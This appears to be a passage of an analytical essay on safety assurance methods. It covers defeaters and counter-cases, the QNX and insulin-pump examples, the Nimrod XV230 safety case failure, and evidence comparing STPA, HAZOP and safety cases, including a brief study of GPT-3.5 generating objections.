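Engineers attach each defeater to the part of the argument it challenges. In Clarissa, a prototype tool for this method, the affected claim counts as unsupported until they show that the doubt is mistaken, change the argument or the system, or accept the remaining risk and record that decision. For example, designers may have good reasons to expect no more than two faults on any mission and build a system that tolerates two. A third fault is still possible, so they should work out how likely it is and what it would do.

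Engineers can go further and write a counter-case, a complete argument that the system is unsafe. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, based the method now known as eliminative argumentation on this reversal. Its users gain confidence in a claim by ruling out the reasons it might be false, called defeaters, and accept the claim only when they have eliminated them all. Francis Bacon recommended much the same procedure for scientific theories in 1620.

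People can eliminate only the doubts they have thought of, and they must decide when to stop looking for more. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is to stop when one is confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. The people who apply this rule are often the ones who built the system. Engineers on a desert railway might correctly dismiss wet leaves on the track as not credible, but that judgment would no longer hold if the train were sold to a country with trees.

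The most useful evidence that the reversal works comes from *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019). Between 2010 and 2016, BlackBerry QNX prepared six assurance cases for its operating system for cars, trains and medical devices. Each used GSN and a network of probabilities, and satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company asked its engineers to argue that the product was unsafe, and then tried to eliminate their arguments. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some were trivial. Others needed changes that would take time, and the company had to send thirteen requests to its certifier. In each, it admitted a departure from the rules and gave a plan to correct it.

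One problem concerned an automatic check of the program code. Programmers had to publish the results whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years the company had asked whether they were doing this. The programmers said they were, and a sample of the records supported this. In 2018 the company asked whether anyone could think of a time when they had not. Some programmers replied that people did not always publish new results after correcting code that a reviewer had sent back. This had bothered them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

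In another case, the engineers challenged the company's tests of how the system responds to random errors. They could not rule out that the artificial errors differed from those that occur in service, so the company began making the tests more realistic.

The company made this before-and-after comparison itself. Any fresh look at a product might find something, and no second team spent the same time searching in the old way. Hobbs says that ordinary audits could have found all the problems he describes, and he does not report that any of them had caused harm. Still, programmers at the same company gave a different answer about the same process when the question about the code checks changed. That is close to what Leveson's objection predicts, and it suggests that the remedy can take little effort.

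Hobbs's second precaution is to settle the argument before collecting any evidence. He shows the claims alone to everyone with an interest in the decision and asks whether they would be convinced if the evidence existed. They usually ask for more. Authors who do this cannot quietly shape their claims around test reports they already have, although they can still choose favourable evidence for each claim.

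### The infusion pump

The method in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* makes the search for doubts part of writing the argument. Whenever authors add a layer of claims, they must look for serious challenges to it and decide how to answer them before adding the next. People outside the team then review the case, and the operators keep it up to date once the system is in use.

Richard Hawkins, who devised the method, demonstrates it on an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The hazard log lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The first draft of the argument has one claim for each, so it covers the whole log. The next step is to challenge this draft.

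*Challenges to the infusion pump's safety case, from* Developing Compelling Safety Cases

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump that the factory makes | Give reasons to trust the document, such as the engineers' qualifications and the review process |
| Users may modify the pump | Reject the challenge, because tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof |
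| Users may not follow the guide | Train them, and audit how they use the pump |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Give reasons to trust the search for hazards, and have users report new ones |
| Earlier pumps have caused allergic reactions, which are not in the log | Add the hazard to the log and a fourth claim to the argument |

The last row matters most. With this method, the author has to look for what is wrong with the list of hazards, and so has a reason to consider experience with other pumps.

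However, Hawkins invented the example and knew about the missing hazard from the start, so it illustrates the method without testing it. Anyone who compared the log with reports on earlier pumps would have found the same hazard, even without an argument. He plans to try the method on more complex systems and with independent developers.

The response to the fourth challenge shows how the bias can return. It cites a rigorous and clearly defined process, qualified staff and a thorough review to support the claim that the log is complete. A team could probably have said most of this about the original log, which lacked a hazard already known from other pumps. If an incomplete log is almost as likely as a complete one to have this support, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the support is weak evidence of completeness. A second team's independent search would be better evidence, because it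 could have found the allergy.

### Outside reviewers

Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent and diligent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but they point out that reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end of a project. By then the team has committed to a design. Hawkins therefore recommends reviews at several stages. Outsiders may know of accidents that the authors have not heard of, and they can notice assumptions that the team takes for granted.

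Leveson replies that reviewers are biased too. This must sometimes be true, but they need not be biased in the same direction. In the capital punishment experiment, students found fault with whichever study contradicted their expectations. A regulator could therefore choose reviewers who expect the system to fail, or judge reviewers by the faults they find.

Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, thought the real concern was that readers may accept an argument they cannot follow. He imagined a reader facing hundreds of pages of argument, half of which depend on mathematics the reader does not understand. That reader would be accepting the conclusion almost on faith. Ladkin would not call this confirmation bias, since the reader may have had no opinion beforehand. Defeaters do not solve this problem, and a long record of doubts and answers could make it worse by adding pages.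 Hawkins suggests hiding that record from the main diagram unless readers choose to display it.

Engineers can also ask a language model for objections. In an early test, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two assurance cases, one at a time and with no other information about the systems. One covered the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other covered a small drone's battery. Human analysts had written 123 defeaters for the two cases. The model fully matched more than half of these, partly matched over a third, and missed 17.

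Many of the misses involved an assumption built into the claim, which the model seldom questioned. For example, one claim about the collider concerned the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model assumed it was. A team's own bias is also hardest to see in unstated assumptions, so the model was weakest where the authors most needed help.

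GPT-3.5 produced five plausible objections about the drone that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might drain its battery dodging obstacles such as birds, which do attack drones. But GPT-3.5 also produced repetitive and far-fetched objections, including some about budgets, that someone has to read. The model is several generations old, so what it missed is weak evidence of what current models would overlook.

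### Whether a prescribed process escapes the bias

Leveson concludes that individual arguments will not work as well as "prescriptive regulation based on historical precedent" unless someone finds a way to combat the bias. For some rules she has a good case. If a rule requires a pressure test on every joint and sets the pass mark, a shipyard that wants to finish on time cannot choose which joints to test, so the chance that a bad joint passes depends very little on what anyone hopes the test will show.

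Ladkin, while arguing against her, gives an example that supports her. An international standard for electronic safety systems lets companies reuse software that has worked reliably elsewhere, provided they have "adequate documentation" and the new use is close enough to the old one. Most people do not know what documentation would be adequate, and suppliers protest when they find out. Assessors then come under pressure to accept less. Ladkin proposes spelling out what evidence is needed, which would make the rule more prescriptive.

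A rule requiring hazard analysis is different because it leaves most of the choices to the analysts. They decide where the system ends, who appears in the control structure, which circumstances to consider and when to stop. In the train door example, they could leave out the maintenance staff who isolate faulty doors, or stop after finding three of the four hazards. A team that expects the door to be safe, or is close to a deadline, can make these omissions in good faith and still complete every step of the prescribed method.

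To fill in an STPA table, analysts must work out when each command would be dangerous, so they have to imagine the system going wrong. An author who starts from the claim "the door is safe" has no such prompt. This gives hazard analysis a real advantage over an ordinary safety argument, though a smaller one over an argument that includes defeaters. The advantage also weakens once the analysts have found a hazard and must decide how likely it is and whether the controls are enough, because they are then judging their own colleagues' design. Leveson herself has described hazard logs in which the numbers always seem to meet the target.

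The QNX problems are direct evidence that compliance can hide bias. The company had required programmers to publish the results of their code checks and had asked them whether they did. The reassuring answers came from an audit of whether people were following a process, the kind of check Leveson prefers to an argument. White adds that an engineer can ignore a bad test result under either system, and calls this dishonest in both. White was replying to Ladkin, who had reported that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to aviation authorities, who do not ask for a safety case, and to regulators who do. Ladkin saw no difference in how assessors approached the two. That is only his impression, but if the documents and the readers are alike, it is hard to see why the bias would affect only one process.

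The safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for any safety activity, including hazard analysis, that makes people more confident without giving them any information about the danger. The result of such an activity is equally likely whether or not the system is safe, a likelihood ratio of 1, but people treat the ratio as higher. Rae and Alexander found instances in past accidents. Accident histories cannot show how common the problem is, because nobody investigates the equally uninformative reviews of systems that turned out to be safe.

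A company could test how often its reviews miss hazards. It could take a design with a known flaw, delete the flaw from the hazard log, and give the design to ten review teams that have not seen it. If seven teams find the flaw, an unsafe design of that kind passes review about 30% of the time, the figure assumed earlier for the hostile search. If only one team finds it, the figure is 90%, and a clean report from such a review should not reassure anyone. The same trial would work for teams that use STPA, write safety cases, or do both. It would probably overestimate how well all of them find hazards, because it can only use hazards that somebody has already found.

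## What failed in the Nimrod safety case

Between 2001 and 2005, three organisations worked on a safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft, but none of them dealt with a dangerous flaw in its design. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and broke up, killing all 14 people on board. Leveson uses the accident to argue against safety cases, while their defenders use it to argue for doing them properly.

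Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry. The government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009, three years after the accident. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary.

### The fire

The manufacturers had introduced three flaws over twenty years. In about 1969 they fitted a crossfeed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so the crew could restart an engine in flight. The duct ran close to fuel pipes in a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay. In about 1979 they added an air-conditioning unit that drew on the same hot air. In about 1989 they fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment.

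XV230 had just taken on fuel from a tanker aircraft. Haddon-Cave's summary concludes that some of it most probably overflowed, collected in the dry bay and caught fire on the duct, which could reach about 400°C. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the bay had no fire suppression. The crew could not reach the fire, and according to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, the aircraft broke up six minutes after they detected it.

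The source of the fuel is not certain because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it. The fuel could also have come from a leaking pipe coupling or, less probably, from damage caused by a failed duct. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited it. The safety case therefore did not have to predict the overflow, because making sure that fuel in the bay could never touch hot metal would have dealt with both the overflow and the leaking coupling.

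### Hazard H73

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed the aircraft in service, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Hugh Pennington, a bacteriologist who reviewed the report in the London Review of Books (*Normalisation of deviance*), wrote that the safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years.

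The danger in the dry bay arose because two systems were too close together. AAPWG, a British military working group on ageing aircraft, calls this a zonal hazard. Analysts look for such hazards by examining an aircraft one compartment at a time, and BAE Systems surveyed the Nimrod in this way. The survey identified the right place, and BAE Systems recorded the fire risk from the duct in the hazard log as H73.

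BAE Systems then failed to assess the hazard properly. When it handed the work over in 2004, H73 was still "Open" and "Unclassified", because nobody had decided how serious it was. Of all the hazards, 40% were open and 30% were unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

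The customer could have found out by reading the reports. The project team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team then had to classify the outstanding hazards itself, and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher, Army Technology reported. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, Haddon-Cave found that the team's safety manager, who had little supervision, assessed hazards in a "slapdash" manner and did not tell his superiors when he realised he had overlooked important matters.

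There is only weak evidence of why the danger seemed so remote. An anonymous contributor to *Nimrod Information*, a thread on a pilots' forum, wrote that the person who drafted the safety case had noticed the fuel and hot-air pipes but believed that the hot-air pipes were cold in flight. If this is true, one mistake could account for the grade. The probability of a fire is

P(fire) = P(fuel in the bay) × P(ignition | fuel in the bay)

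If the duct is cold, the second factor is close to zero, so a fire is improbable even in an aircraft that often leaks fuel. If the duct is hot and exposed, the grade depends on how often fuel gets into the bay. Fuel leaks on Nimrods had risen from about 10 a year in 1983 to about 40 in 2006, even though the fleet had shrunk. Any crew member who used the duct could have corrected the mistake, but Haddon-Cave found that the project team had not involved the aircraft's operators enough.

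In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The rupture was a good reason to reopen H73 because it showed that the duct was hot in service and could fail. XV230 was still flying with the same flaws 22 months later.

### Three kinds of failure

The failures fall into three groups, depending on whether the hazard analysis, the argument or the review went wrong.

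*Failures in the Nimrod safety case (original classification)*

| What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems did not properly assess H73 | Hazard analysis |
| Nobody dealt with the fire risk from refuelling in flight | Hazard analysis |
| The project team classified H73 as "Tolerable" | Hazard analysis |
| The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe | Argument |
| They treated the work as complete although many hazards were open | Argument |
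| BAE Systems did not disclose how many hazards were open | Review |
| The project team and QinetiQ approved reports they had not properly read | Review |

The assumption of safety affected everything else. Haddon-Cave describes a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which made the safety case a "tickbox" exercise. This was confirmation bias, and the reasoning was poor because the Nimrod had all three flaws only from about 1989. At the handover in 2004, only about 15 years of its flying record were relevant.

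Suppose, with an invented figure, that the flaws would destroy one aircraft every 30 years on average. The chance of 15 years without a loss would then be

e^(−15/30) ≈ 0.61

A clean record was therefore more likely than not, even if the flaws were that dangerous. The RAF had also begun to use the Nimrod heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, so the aircraft's earlier history was becoming a worse guide to its safety.

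The other failure in the argument could be detected without statistics. A log in which 40% of the hazards are open cannot show that a design controls every hazard. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the inquiry called the work "archaeological" because it documented the aircraft's past instead of analysing its dangers. A written claim that engineers had controlled H73 would have needed evidence, and there was none.

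BAE Systems' silence about the open hazards fits the table least well. It was a failure of honesty that neither a better hazard analysis method nor a better notation would have prevented. Reviewers would still have discovered it if they had read the reports.

The hazard analysis failures matter most. A well-organised argument that cited the "Tolerable" classification would have reached the wrong conclusion, and a diligent reviewer might have accepted it. If the project team had classified H73 correctly, it would have had to act on the hazard even if the rest of the safety case was badly written. The review failures are harder to excuse, because the reviewers could have seen that the work was unfinished just by opening the reports.

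### What the inquiry blamed

In the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave writes that design flaws played a crucial part in the accident and organisational causes a major one. He traces the organisational causes to years of cuts and reorganisation, during which the Ministry's logistics organisation had to reduce its costs by 20% in five years. Priorities shifted towards "business" and financial targets at the expense of safety and airworthiness, he writes. He blames BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ for the failure of the safety case itself. The summary does not support Leveson's claim, in her slides, that the investigation "placed primary responsibility for accident on use of safety cases".

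He also calls the safety case the best opportunity to find the flaws. He concludes that if its authors had used "proper skill, care and attention", they would have identified and dealt with the fire risks, and XV230 would not have been lost. But Leveson is right that he condemned existing practice. His list of faults in the military airworthiness system includes a safety case regime that was "ineffective and wasteful".

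Hawkins quotes the same conclusion in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* to support the view that safety cases are crucial if people use them effectively. This is also an overstatement. Haddon-Cave saw the purpose of a safety case as to "identify, assess, and mitigate potentially catastrophic hazards", which is mostly hazard analysis and control. His conclusion therefore means that competent people doing this work would have prevented the accident, and Leveson would agree. The conclusion does not show whether a structured argument would have added anything to that work.

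Leveson could make a stronger objection by citing the finding that the handover meetings lulled the project team and QinetiQ into "a false sense of security". A reassuring document can be worse than none if it stops people from looking for flaws. However, the flaws had gone uncorrected for years before anyone began the safety case, so the lack of one had not led people to look either.

BAE Systems blamed its own conduct rather than the method. In *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company apologised for failings "in our application of our internal processes and procedures".

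### From safety case to risk case

Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep safety cases but write them itself instead of contracting them out, make them more focused and proportionate, and call them "Risk Cases". He also recommended an independent airworthiness authority. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains that a risk case would give reasonable confirmation that the operator was keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable. It would follow six principles, abbreviated SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

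These recommendations match the failures fairly well. People are more likely to read a short document, and an author who works with the aircraft's crews can ask them when a duct is hot. The new name, "risk case", was meant to discourage authors from assuming at the start that the aircraft is safe. It would have done little about the wrong classification of H73, since a project team can misjudge a risk whatever the document is called.

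The new name did not catch on. The Military Aviation Authority still calls its documents safety cases, although its manual has a chapter on their pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also kept the term "safety case" and added an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings to its guidance. Matthew Squair, an engineer replying to Leveson on the safety mailing list in 2014, suspected that people kept the word "safety" because they still expected the author to be an advocate. Habit is at least as likely an explanation. Regulators that teach their staff about the Nimrod have kept the more useful part of the advice.

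### Whether another method would have caught the error

Any answer to this is a judgement, because nobody can send the analysts back to 2003 with a different method.

A strict hazard log procedure would probably have stopped the handover. Les Chambers, another participant in the exchange with Leveson, described writing the safety case for an environmental control system on an underground railway in Asia, a project that employed 50 people for three years. At the end, Chambers checked that every entry in the hazard log had evidence of corrective action. Anyone who did this for the Nimrod would have stopped at H73 and at many other hazards.

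The same check would have been less useful once the project team had classified H73 as "Tolerable", because the entry then looked finished. To find the mistake, the checker would have needed the evidence behind the classification, such as measurements of the duct's temperature in flight and records of fuel leaks. *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, another forum thread, includes a post quoting what appears to be a later QinetiQ analysis that rated hot surfaces near fuel as a high or very high risk. If the quotation is genuine, ordinary hazard analysis could rate the hazard correctly, though by then people knew which hazard to examine.

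Strict rules also need enforcement. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ's approval was contrary to the relevant regulations and standards, and that the project team had not followed its own safety management plan.

STPA would have helped most with the overflow. The command "transfer fuel" becomes unsafe if it continues for too long, so analysts would have had to ask where the excess fuel would go. Listing the information the crew needed might also have drawn attention to the lack of fire warnings. FlightGlobal reported that the crew did not realise at first how serious the fire was, because the aircraft had too little equipment to alert them.

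But because a control diagram normally leaves out physical layout, an analyst could have listed the overflow without noticing that the fuel might run into a bay with a hot duct. STPA would still have needed a survey of the compartments. And since H73 was already in the log, a better search for hazards would not have corrected H73's classification. Done carefully, STPA would most plausibly have given the team a second reason to worry about the dry bay, but a team that already believed the aircraft was safe could have dismissed both reasons.

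Pennington knew of a hazard analysis that had failed in much the same way. He had led the inquiry into a 2005 *E. coli* outbreak in Wales, which began with a butcher who had a written analysis of food hazards and the points at which to control them. In the London Review of Books, he wrote that the document contained false statements, claimed that meat cooled at a physically impossible speed, and left out products the butcher bought in, even though mishandling them caused the outbreak. The environmental health officers who inspected the business did not notice these faults.

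## Evidence that either approach makes systems safer

The Nimrod and Welsh butcher disasters show that a safety case and a hazard analysis can each fail badly, but not how often either fails or how many accidents careful ones prevent. Most tests of STPA compare it with an older method on the same system, and much of the evidence about safety cases comes from asking people who write or review them.

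### Finding hazards and preventing accidents

The comparisons nearly all count hazards, or causes of hazards. An extra entry in a hazard log prevents an accident only if the designers act on it, their change works, and the hazard would otherwise have caused an accident. For each extra hazard, the average number of accidents prevented is roughly

*a* × *w* × *r*

where *a* is the probability that the designers act, *w* is the probability that their change works, and *r* is the average number of accidents the hazard would cause if they left it alone. Adding up the results for all the extra hazards gives the benefit of finding them.

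In a hypothetical example, one method finds 30 extra hazards, each with an *r* of one in 10,000, and another finds one extra hazard with an *r* of one in ten. If the designers fix them all, the first method prevents 0.003 accidents on average and the second prevents 0.1. A longer list of hazards is therefore weak evidence of fewer accidents, especially since fixes can themselves cause accidents. It is still a good sign, because nobody knows in advance which hazards matter most.

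### Spacecraft, missiles and brakes

The Japanese space agency, JAXA, used fault trees when it developed the HTV, an uncrewed spacecraft that carried supplies to the International Space Station. In a joint project, JAXA and MIT later applied STPA to the same spacecraft. Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues (2014), in *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*, report that STPA found every hazardous scenario in the fault trees and also found additional causes. The causes Leveson lists in her slides on the project include failed components, late feedback and astronauts who misjudge what the spacecraft is doing.

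STPA found every cause in the fault trees, so on this spacecraft, at least, it could have replaced them for finding scenarios, though not for calculating probabilities. If it had missed some of those causes, engineers would have needed both methods, even if STPA had found more causes overall.

However, the STPA team analysed the spacecraft second, and any second analysis might have found something new. The team also had expectations about the result. An earlier paper from the project, *Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (Ishimatsu and colleagues, 2010), had already described the standard techniques as having limited use for software. Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the STPA Handbook, were two of the 2014 paper's nine authors.

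The missile defence analysis, which delayed testing and deployment by six months, had no comparison group. Leveson states in her slides that fault trees and other standard techniques could not have found many of the launch scenarios, but she doesn't describe a team that tried. The delay is good evidence that the military took the findings seriously enough to change its plans, so *a* in the formula was high. Nobody knows *r*, the chance that one of those scenarios would have launched a missile.

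*A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) compares STPA with the standard aircraft safety assessment, using the wheel brake system from ARP 4761's worked example. Using a published example makes the comparison easy to check. But the example has no service history, so it cannot show which method would have predicted problems in service.

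### Comparisons from the aviation industry

The largest collection of results is in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that summarises 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation. The table lists five that include a comparison. One of them includes functional hazard analysis, a standard aviation method for working out what would happen if each function of an aircraft failed.

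*Comparisons summarised by* Thomas and Van Houdt

| Who ran it | System | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Beihang University, 2013 | Flight navigation software and related systems | Fault trees and FMEA did not prevent the unsafe behaviour behind 20 serious events, and STPA identified the gaps |
| Embraer, 2016 | Smoke control on an aircraft | STPA found extra accident scenarios and hidden assumptions about people's behaviour |
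| MIT and the US Air Force, 2017 | Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft | Functional hazard analysis had no coverage of five of nine kinds of unsafe coordination, and only partial coverage of the other four |
| MIT, 2020 | A cooling system with automatic and human controls | Of STPA, fault trees and FMEA, only STPA found the flaws behind real incidents |
| L3Harris, 2020 | Not stated | STPA identified relevant hazards six times as fast as standard techniques |

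Two of these come from aircraft or defence companies, which have no obvious reason to favour MIT and would want to know if a method they pay engineers to learn doesn't work. But none of the 60 summaries includes a hazard that another method found and STPA missed. Either this never happened, which would be remarkable, or people seldom present such results at the annual STPA workshops, where most of the summaries come from.

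The comparison on unmanned aircraft measured both methods against nine kinds of unsafe coordination, all of which STPA covers, so functional hazard analysis could only match STPA or do worse. A fairer comparison would measure them against the combined findings of both methods, or against incidents that neither team had seen.

In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner of the University of Stuttgart published a controlled experiment in which 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train door, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision avoidance system. STPA led to a wider range of software safety requirements but took longer. The students' ratings showed no significant difference in how easy the methods were to understand or use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner have built software tools for STPA but did not invent it, so their experiment is some of the better evidence that STPA's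 advantage does not depend on its inventors' involvement. But the students were a small group of beginners working on simplified systems, and the experiment did not test whether the requirements they produced would make those systems safer.

Leveson reasonably objects that in published comparisons of STPA with an older method, the people using the older method are usually experts, while those using STPA are often new to it. If so, these experiments may underestimate what STPA can do, but they may still predict fairly well what will happen when a company first adopts it.

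### A fire at a fertilizer plant

The process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, mostly uses hazard and operability studies (HAZOP). A team goes through the design one section at a time and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For "no flow", the team asks what could stop the flow in that pipe, what would happen next and whether anything would prevent harm. The team therefore looks for deviations from the intended design, which is broader than looking for broken parts.

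Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison of HAZOP with STPA. The study examined the carbon dioxide removal system at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP that produced 436 recommended actions, and independent reviewers checked the results. After opening, the plant had a hydrogen fire. A valve should have cut off the seal gas supply whenever a reactor called the methanator shut down automatically, but nobody had specified this, and the HAZOP team missed the omission.

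A second team then applied STPA to the same system without knowing about the fire. It had less than half the people and time that the HAZOP team had, and it knew less about the plant. It could ask questions, but the answers could use only material from before the plant opened. Leveson reports that this team anticipated the causes of the incident and recommended the corrections the plant's owners worked out afterwards. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. The HAZOP team was much worse at finding missing logic in the automatic controls, conflicts between controllers and operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation.

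This design is much stronger than most of the others because both teams were experts, neither knew the answer, and their results were tested against a real event. The people who answered the STPA team's questions may have known about the fire, but the rule about what information they could use should have limited any hints. The study was not fully independent, since John Thomas appears to have co-written it.

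The choice of plant is a bigger problem. The researchers tested the methods on an incident that the HAZOP had already missed, so HAZOP could not score on it. Suppose each method finds 90% of serious flaws and they miss flaws independently. On the flaws that HAZOP missed, HAZOP would score 0% and STPA would score 90%, although the two are equally good.

The study shows that a skilled STPA team can find a serious flaw that a skilled HAZOP team missed, and with fewer people, but it can't show how often the reverse happens. To learn that, researchers would have to choose plants before anyone knew of an incident, have both kinds of team analyse each plant, and wait to see what incidents occurred. Leveson herself calls for more comparisons with HAZOP, including of cost.

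### What the regulators' experts thought

The FAA report also contains an evaluation by about 20 experts from the FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Brazil's civil aviation authority, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. Over 80% of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They learned STPA, applied it to real systems that had already passed the standard assessments, and compared their findings with the earlier ones. The organisers told them what had gone wrong with the systems in service only after this comparison.

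Thomas and Van Houdt report that the experts found real flaws that professional teams using existing methods had overlooked. In the final survey, more than two-thirds of respondents answered every question favourably. All of them said that STPA offered something beyond current practice. About 70 FAA staff who had earlier attended three internal classes that included STPA also reported that the agency would benefit from using it.

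These people had no product to sell, and many of them review safety assessments for a living, so their view that STPA fills a gap deserves some weight. But the evaluation has the same selection problem as the fertilizer study, because its test cases were flaws that the standard methods had missed. Also, no second group spent the same amount of time re-examining the systems with the standard methods. Thomas led the work, and Van Houdt was one of the FAA officials who sponsored it.

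Most of the experts also believed that STPA would catch the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a sensor. STPA seems well suited to this because an analyst would have to ask when a nose-down command is dangerous and what could make the software give it then.

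But the experts answered after long discussions of what had gone wrong, and some had missed part of those discussions. Someone who knows that the software acted on a false sensor reading can easily imagine writing that scenario down. The survey therefore measures how plausible the experts found the claim. It doesn't test whether a team in Boeing's position, with a deadline and no knowledge of the crashes, would have written the scenario down and persuaded managers to act on it.

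Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the evaluation did not cover a full certification project, and write that success is limited unless a team includes an experienced STPA facilitator. Some participants pointed out that companies have little reason to tell regulators about hazards found with a new method, because this can raise new concerns and lengthen certification. The published record may therefore omit some of STPA's successes as well as its failures.

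### Two engine shutdowns

One case in the FAA report comes closer to a real prediction. In 2014 Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine control system on a large aircraft. The system had already passed its safety assessment and independent reviews and completed two years of flight tests. STPA revealed the causes of a critical problem that the earlier work had missed, along with 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. The engineers had to make several late design changes.

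Other aircraft had FAA-approved control systems with the same purpose, developed without STPA. On one of these aircraft, the control system shut down both engines during operation, though nobody died. Later the same thing happened again. Thomas and Van Houdt write that both events occurred exactly as the STPA results had predicted years earlier, and that the new procedures, requirements and software introduced after the second event matched the solutions in those results.

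A prediction published before an event is better evidence than a survey done afterwards because hindsight can't have shaped it, though hindsight can still shape the judgement that the prediction matched. Here, one of STPA's developers judged the match, and a list of more than 30 causes has many chances to match something. Still, two engines shutting down on a software command is a specific event, and a match on both the causes and the remedies would be hard to attribute to chance.

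The case also shows why finding a hazard is not enough. The STPA results had existed for years, but both shutdowns still happened because nobody had applied the results to the other aircraft. The changes may well have prevented an accident on the aircraft that Rolls-Royce analysed, but *a* was zero on the others.

Google has used STPA to prevent outages of its services. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas of a pilot study in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They identified defects, and doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The study took little staff time, and its benefit is an estimate of what might have happened.

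Google began training staff in STPA in 2021 with a class of 40. It reports that the method has revealed unknown problems, which its engineers fixed before they could cause outages. Outages are less serious than deaths or injuries, but they are easier to study because a large company has many of them. Google could apply STPA to a randomly chosen half of a set of similar services and count the outages in both halves over the following year. Such a trial would provide better evidence about prevention than most of the aviation comparisons do.

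### The offshore accident rates

Accident records should be the most direct evidence about safety cases. In her 2011 paper on certification, Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases had "experienced much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil exploration and production as her example. Wilkinson replied in *“The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation”: A Review* (2011, revised 2014) that she gave no source and that the published North Sea figures did not support her claim.

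Leveson also doesn't say what the rates were higher than. If she meant the rates in other industries, the difference could reflect the danger of extracting oil and gas under pressure. Governments also tend to demand safety cases from industries that have just had a disaster, as Britain did after Piper Alpha, so an industry's poor safety record may be the reason it has safety cases rather than a result of them. A useful comparison would need similar platforms with and without safety cases, or the same platforms before and after adopting them.

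The figures Wilkinson cites don't allow a comparison with a period without safety cases, because they begin in the late 1990s and the British offshore regime began in the early 1990s. He also accepts that injury statistics are a poor guide, because the number of workers who miss a shift after a fall has little to do with the chance of an explosion.

Major disasters are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose that under the old rules the North Sea would have had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha once every 20 years on average. Even if safety cases made no difference, the chance of having no such disaster would be about 37% over 20 years and 5% over 60 years. Wilkinson is right that Leveson's statement lacks support, so it is not evidence against safety cases. But his reply is not evidence that they reduced accidents, and he says their influence is hard to separate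 from everything else that changed.

### Reviews of the evidence for safety cases

Wilkinson complains that Leveson made too little use of the one substantial study available, a 2003 literature review of the British regime by the firm Vectra. He quotes its finding of "good support" for the view that the regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Vectra attributed the improvement mainly to the need to review systems and processes systematically. Some organisations had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinions on safety culture were mixed but generally positive. Some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost, and one or two reportedly found that continuing to operate could become uneconomic.

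Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, so its conclusions concern what people believed. The conclusions also give Leveson more support than Wilkinson suggests. If the benefit came from examining the operation systematically, a law requiring a thorough hazard analysis might have achieved much of it without a structured argument. But these companies had apparently not done such an analysis until they had to write a safety case.

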